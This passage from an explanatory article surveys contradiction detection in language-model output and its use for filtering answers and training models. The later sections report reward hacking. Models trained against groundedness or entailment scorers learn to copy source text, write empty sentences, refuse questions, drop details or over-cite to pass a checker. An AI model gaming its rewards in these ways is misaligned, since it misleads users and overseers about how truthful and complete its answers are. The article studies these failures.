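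The position of the contradictory statement also mattered, but its effect varied between models. Four small reasoning models did better when the statement came last. One of them, a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, was right 90% of the time when it came last and 55% when it came first. Two larger models did better when it came first, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored about the same in both positions. Each figure comes from at most 20 prompts, so even fairly large differences could be due to chance.

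None of these experiments tests a 2026 frontier model on subtle contradictions that can only be found by combining several passages. In one such task, from *LongHarness Bench* (2026), an agent receives 700 memos containing 2,500 statements about people, organisations and objects, and has to identify the 15 memos that conflict with the others. No memo looks wrong by itself. In one example, a memo states that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, another assigns her to Monday at 9 a.m., and a third assigns the Algebra 101 teacher to Friday at 2 p.m. Many other memos are closely related but consistent, so searching for similar wording isn't enough.

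An agent could search the memos separately for each suspicious statement, but it would read the same memos repeatedly and could still miss conflicts that appear only when it combines several memos. In a more efficient strategy that *LongHarness Bench* describes, the agent reads everything once, puts the statements into a table or graph of relationships, and checks what follows from combining the entries. For the inquiry report, a detector could record every dated event, so that the fire on 28 April and the valve replacement on 3 May would appear a few lines apart instead of 229 pages apart.

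This works only if the table preserves the details that conflict. One of the story-writing systems Wan and Chen tested replaces the earlier chapters with a summary, which it rewrites after each new chapter. In an early chapter of one story, a character, Dr Vale, says she was born in 1961. The summary later changes this to "approximately 1963", and a chapter near the end gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. A detector that compared this later chapter with the summary would find no contradiction.

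## Using the check to correct answers and train models

Detecting contradictions changes a model's output only if someone uses the results. A program can delete the flagged claim, show a warning or pick another answer, and developers can use the results to train the model. Any of these may reduce contradictions without reducing false statements. For example, a summary corrected to match a misprint in its source is wrong. Most experiments measure agreement with a text, and only a few compare the output with an outside record of the facts.

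### Blocking, warning and human review

Suppose that a model writes 1,000 claims about a set of documents, and 20 of them contradict the documents. A detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 16 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 sound claims. Its precision is

16 / (16 + 49) = 25%

Precision is this low because only 2% of the claims contradict the documents.

A program that blocks every flagged claim deletes 65 claims, 49 of them sound. Only 4 of the remaining 935 contradict the documents, so the contradiction rate falls from 2% to 0.4%. This is worthwhile if letting a contradiction through does more than about three times as much harm as losing a sound claim (49/16). A program that blocks every answer containing a flagged claim loses far more sound material. If each answer makes 20 claims and the false alarms are independent, it holds back 64% of the answers that contain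 no contradiction (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Blocking flagged claims reduces falsehoods less than it reduces contradictions. Suppose the documents are accurate, and another 60 of the 1,000 claims are false but concern things the documents don't mention. The detector flags about three of these by accident. Blocking then removes 80% of the contradictions but only 24% of the falsehoods, which fall from 80 to 61.

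Warnings keep the 49 sound claims in the text, but three out of four warnings are false alarms, and readers who check a few and find nothing wrong may ignore the rest. Readers may also assume that unmarked claims have been verified, although 61 of the 935 are false. Showing the conflicting passages next to each warning would help, because a reader who sees pages 12 and 241 side by side can check the claim about the valve in seconds.

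A human reviewer who reads only the flagged claims finds one contradiction in every four, compared with one in 50 without the detector. Seo and colleagues needed four minutes per claim for their disputed cases. At that rate, reviewing the 65 flagged claims takes a little over four hours, and reviewing all 1,000 would take 67. The reviewer does not see the four contradictions that the detector missed.

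A higher threshold might reduce recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 1%. The detector would then raise 12 correct flags and about 10 false ones, a precision of 55%, and miss eight contradictions instead of four. The higher threshold suits automatic blocking, while the lower one suits human review, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes but doesn't delete anything. A program can also rewrite flagged sentences instead of deleting them, as Mündler and colleagues did to remove conflicting details.

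### Choosing a consistent set of answers

When a model writes several candidate answers, the simplest way to choose between them with a detector is to keep the one it scores highest. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) uses this method as a baseline, with eight candidates. Having more candidates gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly passes 10% of bad answers and all eight candidates are bad, there is a 57% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.9⁸).

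Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, chose the answers to many questions together. Their system, ConCoRD, works in four steps:

1. A question-answering model proposes candidate answers to each question, with a probability for each.
2. A small language model turns each question and candidate into a statement, such as "Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan".
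3. An NLI model compares the statements in pairs and links those that contradict or imply each other. The system discards links in which the NLI model has little confidence.
4. A solver looks for the set of answers, one per question, with the highest score.

The score is

∏ [*p* / (1 − *p*)]^β × ∏ (1 − *q*)^(1 − β)

The first product runs over the chosen answers, where *p* is the model's probability for an answer and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds. The second runs over the links that the chosen answers break, where *q* is the NLI model's confidence in a link. The researchers used labelled examples to set β, the weight on the model's own confidence. The solver uses only that confidence at β = 1 and only the links at β = 0.

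In their illustration, a model gives Tbilisi as the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia. Suppose we add a third question, "Which country is Kabul the capital of?", and that the model assigns these probabilities:

- Capital of Afghanistan: Tbilisi 0.6, Kabul 0.4
- Capital of Georgia: Tbilisi 0.8, Atlanta 0.2
- Country whose capital is Kabul: Afghanistan 0.7, Pakistan 0.3

The NLI model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to each of three contradictions: Tbilisi being the capital of both countries, Afghanistan having both capitals, and Kabul being the capital of both Afghanistan and Pakistan. Each contradiction in a combination multiplies its score by 0.1. With β = 0.5, both exponents are equal, so they don't affect the ranking and the table omits them. The table shows four of the eight possible combinations.

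| Capital of Afghanistan | Capital of Georgia | Kabul is the capital of | Product of odds | Broken links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | Afghanistan | 14.0 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | Pakistan | 2.57 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Tbilisi | Atlanta | Pakistan | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | Afghanistan | 6.22 | 0 | 6.22 |

The first row has the model's top-ranked answer to every question. The solver picks the last row, which changes one of those answers and gets all three questions right. The third row is as consistent as the last, but the model had low confidence in two of the answers in it.

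Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD's accuracy as well as its consistency by comparing its answers with a database of 12,636 labelled facts about 85 things, such as whether a lion can drink liquids. ConCoRD raised the F1 of two question-answering models, from 0.83 to 0.91 for the smaller and from 0.86 to 0.93 for the larger. When it used only contradictions and ignored implications, the smaller model still reached 0.89 but the larger reached only 0.87, so most of the larger model's gain came from the implications. On questions about images, the method raised the accuracy of two other models by 5 and 2 percentage points. All these models are small and old by current standards.

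More consistent answers were not always more accurate. When the researchers replaced the NLI model's links with hand-collected logical rules, the smaller model's answers broke slightly fewer rules, but its F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.86.

### How a consistent set can be worse

The same procedure can replace a true answer with a false one. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Turkey in three wordings. It answers Ankara to the first with probability 0.8, but Istanbul to the other two with probability 0.7 each. Each time, the other city is the only alternative, and each contradiction again multiplies the score by 0.1.

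| Answers | Product of odds | Broken links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankara, Istanbul, Istanbul | 21.8 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Ankara three times | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Istanbul three times | 1.36 | 0 | 1.36 |

The solver chooses Istanbul three times. This removes the contradictions but raises the number of wrong answers from two to three, although the model was more confident of the true answer than of either false one. The solver prefers the false answers because the product of their odds (2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4) is greater than the odds of the true one (4). ConCoRD raised accuracy in the experiments because the models got most questions right, so their errors were usually outnumbered. Errors that come from a learned misconception may not be outnumbered.

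Mitchell and colleagues found a similar problem with implications. Suppose "a sparrow is a bird" implies ten other statements, and the model wrongly rejects one of them. With a link confidence of 0.9, the solver keeps this belief only if the model is more than 91% confident in it or the solver changes the rejected statement to true. The nine correct consequences don't help, because marking the belief false wouldn't violate any of the implications. The researchers therefore gave extra weight to links where both the belief and its consequence are true, which consistently improved the results.

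### Checking a story as it is written

A program can also check each passage before the model writes the next one, so that an early mistake doesn't spread. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConWriter*, describe a system that does this for fiction without training the underlying model. It keeps two records. One contains things that should stay fixed, such as the premise, the rules of the story's world and the characters' attributes. The other contains things that change, such as events, relationships, the timeline and unresolved plot lines. For each scene, the system follows these steps:

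1. It retrieves the parts of both records that matter for the scene.
2. It lists what must be true before the scene, what the scene must change and what must not happen.
3. The language model drafts the scene.
4. The system checks the draft against the lists and the records. A measure of the model's uncertainty determines how much effort goes into checking and repair.
5. If the system finds a violation, the model rewrites the sentences responsible and the system checks again.
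6. The system updates the record of changes only when no serious violation remains. After too many failed repairs, it rejects the scene.

In a novel about the plant, a scene in which an engineer replaces the valve would have to start with the old valve in place and end with the new one. The list of forbidden changes might include the plant manager's death, because the manager has to testify at the inquiry in a later chapter.

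The researchers tested ConWriter on 20 prompts from ConStory-Bench, with minimum story lengths of 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 words. They compared it with asking the same model to write the whole story at once and with DOME, an earlier system that uses outlines and a memory. The table shows errors per 10,000 words for the shortest and longest settings.

| Model | Minimum words | Whole story at once | DOME | ConWriter |
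|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3,000 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 12,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3,000 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12,000 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3,000 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 12,000 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Some of these improvements are based on very few errors. The researchers report a 79% reduction for Qwen3.5-Plus at 3,000 words, but the published densities and lengths imply that the checker found one error in the 20 stories written at once and one in ConWriter's 20. ConWriter's density is lower because its error was in a story of about 14,000 words. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash are stronger. At 12,000 words, the two sets of stories were about equally long, and the number of errors fell from roughly 16 to 8.

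The checker, an o4-mini system, missed 45% of the planted errors in its own test, so the true numbers of errors are probably higher. ConWriter also looks for roughly the same categories of error that the checker counts. Li, Yang and colleagues caution that their method doesn't guarantee factual accuracy, and a similar system for writing reports would make the text agree with any false date in its record.

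### Training against contradictory replies

Correcting outputs leaves the model itself unchanged, so it may make the same mistakes again. Ordinary training raises the probability of the replies that people wrote, but doesn't directly lower the probability of contradictory ones. In *Don't Say That!*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) added a penalty for this purpose, which they called unlikelihood training. If *y*⁺ is a good reply to a conversation and *y*⁻ a contradictory reply, training minimises

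−Σ log *P*(*y*⁺ₜ) − α Σ log(1 − *P*(*y*⁻ₜ))

where *t* runs over the tokens of each reply and α sets the strength of the penalty. For a token with probability 0.9 the penalty is 2.3, and for one with probability 0.1 it is only 0.1.

The contradictory replies came from an NLI dataset about the invented personalities of people in conversation. Before the extra training, the model predicted contradictions more easily than unrelated replies, with perplexities of 12.5 and 36.7, probably because contradictions repeat many of the words in the earlier statement. After "I do not like running though", for example, it gave a higher probability to "I love running" than to "I despise running". The training raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9 and that of unrelated replies only to 39.4. The model now rated an unrelated reply as more likely than a contradictory one 78% of the time, up from 18%.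 Its perplexity on ordinary dialogue barely changed.

In a test with full conversations, the preference for unrelated replies rose less, from 37% to 70%. Both tests used prepared sentences, and the researchers didn't count how often the model contradicted itself when it wrote freely. The experiment also can't show any change in truthfulness, because there are no facts about whether an invented person likes running.

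### Rewarding agreement with an article

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an NLI model to score one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. For an article *x* and a summary *y*, the total reward is

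(1 − α) log *P*(*x* implies *y*) + α Σ log [π₀(*y*ₜ) / π(*y*ₜ)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token and π₀ the probability before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, so that it doesn't forget how to summarise.

Human raters also judged summaries of 100 articles, with three raters for each summary. They answered "no" if a summary departed even slightly from the article.

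| Training | Supported according to the NLI model | Supported according to people | Covers the main point, according to people | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64% | 27% | 62% | 21.7 |
| Ordinary, without unsupported examples | 75% | 31% | 61% | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.2 | 83% | 39% | 71% | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.1 | 95% | 57% | 78% | 17.7 |

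People were much stricter than the NLI model, but the improvement was about the same by either measure (29 and 31 points). If the summarising model had mainly learned to exploit the NLI model's errors, the gap between the two measures should have grown, but it hardly did. This summarising model was the largest, with 11 billion parameters. The smallest, with 220 million, raised its score by writing summaries half as long as the human ones.

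The larger model also learned to leave out risky details. The researchers examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training. In 27, the model had dropped a detail, such as the arrest of two people on suspicion of manslaughter, and in 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader. Leaving out details can improve a one-sentence summary, and the raters found the new summaries more concise and better focused. But the summary of the inquiry report might then omit whether the repair came before or after the fire.

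People rejected 39 of the 100 summaries by the best model. Only five of these contradicted the article. Most added a name, number or job title that the article didn't mention, and the NLI model had usually accepted the addition. Training can't remove errors that the detector misses. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which the article didn't say. Roit and colleagues suspect that the NLI model was relying on its own knowledge instead of the article. They accept that O'Malley had been an ambassador, so removing the title would not have made the summary more truthful.

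### Learning to follow the context, even when it is false

Later researchers trained models to answer from a supplied text. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with a method they call CANOE, described in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question for each. The 10,000 examples include passages that state the answer directly, passages that require up to four steps of reasoning, mixtures of several passages, and passages containing a deliberate falsehood.

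The model writes a long answer and a short one for each question, and its reward is the sum of three scores of 0 or 1:

- Short answer: it exactly matches the answer in the passage.
- Long answer: a model that reads it instead of the passage can still produce the right short answer.
- Format: the response has the required parts.

Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that has the model write several answers to each question and compares their rewards. For an answer with reward *R*, it computes the advantage

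*A* = (*R* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

On four sets of factual questions with real, sometimes irrelevant, search results, CANOE raised the share of responses that included the correct answer from 44.8% to 51.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and from 45.3% to 50.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Because these scores depend on reference answers, they are some evidence of more truthful output, but a response can include the correct answer and still contain false statements. On three longer tasks, the share of the Llama model's responses that MiniCheck classified as fully supported by their source rose by 6 to 10 points.

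Other tests replace a fact in the passage with a falsehood and count a response as correct only if it repeats the falsehood. On one of these, the trained Llama model's score rose from 52.0% to 74.6%. This is an improvement for a user who wants to know what the passage claims, but it also means the model now states more falsehoods to a user who wants the truth. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without any passage, but gave the passage's false answer only 47.5% of the time. An evaluation based on the context alone marks its other answers wrong, even when they are true.

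Si, Zhao and colleagues also asked their models questions without a passage and found that training had not reduced accuracy. The models still have the knowledge but have learned to follow a passage that contradicts it. Replacing the false passages in training with true ones lowered the average accuracy on short answers from 73.1% to 67.8%, so the false passages contributed to the result. A better response to a doubtful passage would be "The report gives 3 May, but other sources give 3 March". This is truthful even if the report is wrong, but the reward for short answers requires a single answer that matches the passage.

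### Copying, empty sentences and refusals

A model can score well for agreement with a source by copying it. For the inquiry report, it could copy the sentence about the repair from page 12 and the one about the fire from page 241, and never state which came first. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied this with a reward equal to the share of sentences in an answer that a checker considers supported by the retrieved passages. If *s*_c is the share of copied sentences that are supported, *s*_a the share of the model's own sentences that are, and ρ the proportion of copied sentences in the answer, the reward is

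*R* = *s*_a + ρ(*s*_c − *s*_a)

A model can raise its reward by copying more sentences from the passages, without making its own sentences more reliable. For example, if the passages support 96% of copied sentences and 80% of the model's own, going from 40% copied to 100% copied raises the reward from 0.86 to 0.96. Human annotators of an existing dataset labeled 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others as unsupported.

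The researchers trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to maximise this reward, then tried common ways of preventing copying. They tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. In the table, an empty sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column gives the score for whether an answer includes the correct facts from the reference.

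| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With plain GRPO, the model achieved an almost perfect reward by giving short, copied answers that included far fewer correct facts. The penalty for drifting kept the amount of copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the penalty for copying, the model declined to answer most questions.

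GRPO makes this worse because it assigns an answer's advantage to every sentence in it. If an answer gets a high reward, training reinforces its copied and empty sentences along with the good ones.

### Rewards for informative answers

Pham and colleagues instead score each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it is mostly not copied, if the question alone doesn't support it, and if the passages do. For sentences that pass the first two tests, the credit is

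max(0, 1 − ln *g* / ln κ)

where *g* is the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence and κ is the threshold for counting it as supported. If κ = 0.5, a sentence with *g* = 0.9 earns 0.85 and one with *g* = 0.5 earns nothing. The method then compares each sentence with all the sentences that the model wrote for the same question. In one example, an answer had a copied sentence, an empty one and a supported one in the model's own words. GRPO reinforced all three, while the new method reinforced only the last and made the other two less likely.

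Across four models and five datasets, training cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own. These figures come from checkers not used in training, and human annotators confirmed the fall in errors. Two LLM judges rated the answers about as good as those from before training. This is the strongest evidence here that training can make a model's own sentences agree better with a source without making its answers shorter or less informative. The experiment doesn't measure whether the sources were true. The method also gives no credit for an exact quotation, which may be the best answer to a question about a contract.

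Another approach adds a reward for the number of correct claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), an automatic fact-checker finds *F* correct claims among the *T* claims in an answer, and the reward combines three parts:

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × [1 if the answer is better than a reference model's, otherwise 0]

The first part rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality, as judged by a language model. The choice of the weights λ and μ matters a great deal. An answer with 18 correct claims out of 20 scores 0.86 for precision, and one with 30 out of 40 scores 0.73. If both score the same on the third part, the longer answer earns the higher total whenever λ is above about 0.26 (with natural logarithms), although it contains ten incorrect claims instead of two. Rewarding detail to prevent empty answers can therefore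 increase the number of false claims.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards general quality, but penalises excessive length. Rewarding only a correct final answer has its own drawback. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that GRPO with such a reward made small reasoning models more likely to reach correct answers through reasoning that didn't follow the source. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) therefore adds the average factuality score of the *N* reasoning steps to the score for the final answer:

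*R* = *R*_answer + (1/*N*) Σ *R*_factuality(step *j*)

All these rewards depend on the scorer's accuracy. The medical system in *MedAgent-R1* (2026) limits how much its model retrieves, because the model could otherwise cite many observations for each claim until one happened to count as support. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant citations, citing ten of them gives an unsupported claim a 40% chance of passing (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A rising reward during training is therefore weak evidence of better answers. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) trains an answering model against a scoring model that was 83.9% accurate on a benchmark, and describes the resulting reward curve as showing only that the answering model fitted the scoring model.

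Errors in the other direction can discourage true statements. A checker that reads the inquiry report one page at a time gives no credit for the true claim that the engineers replaced the valve after the fire had started, but gives full credit for a sentence that states only the date of the repair. A model trained with this checker would learn to list dates and avoid saying how they relate.
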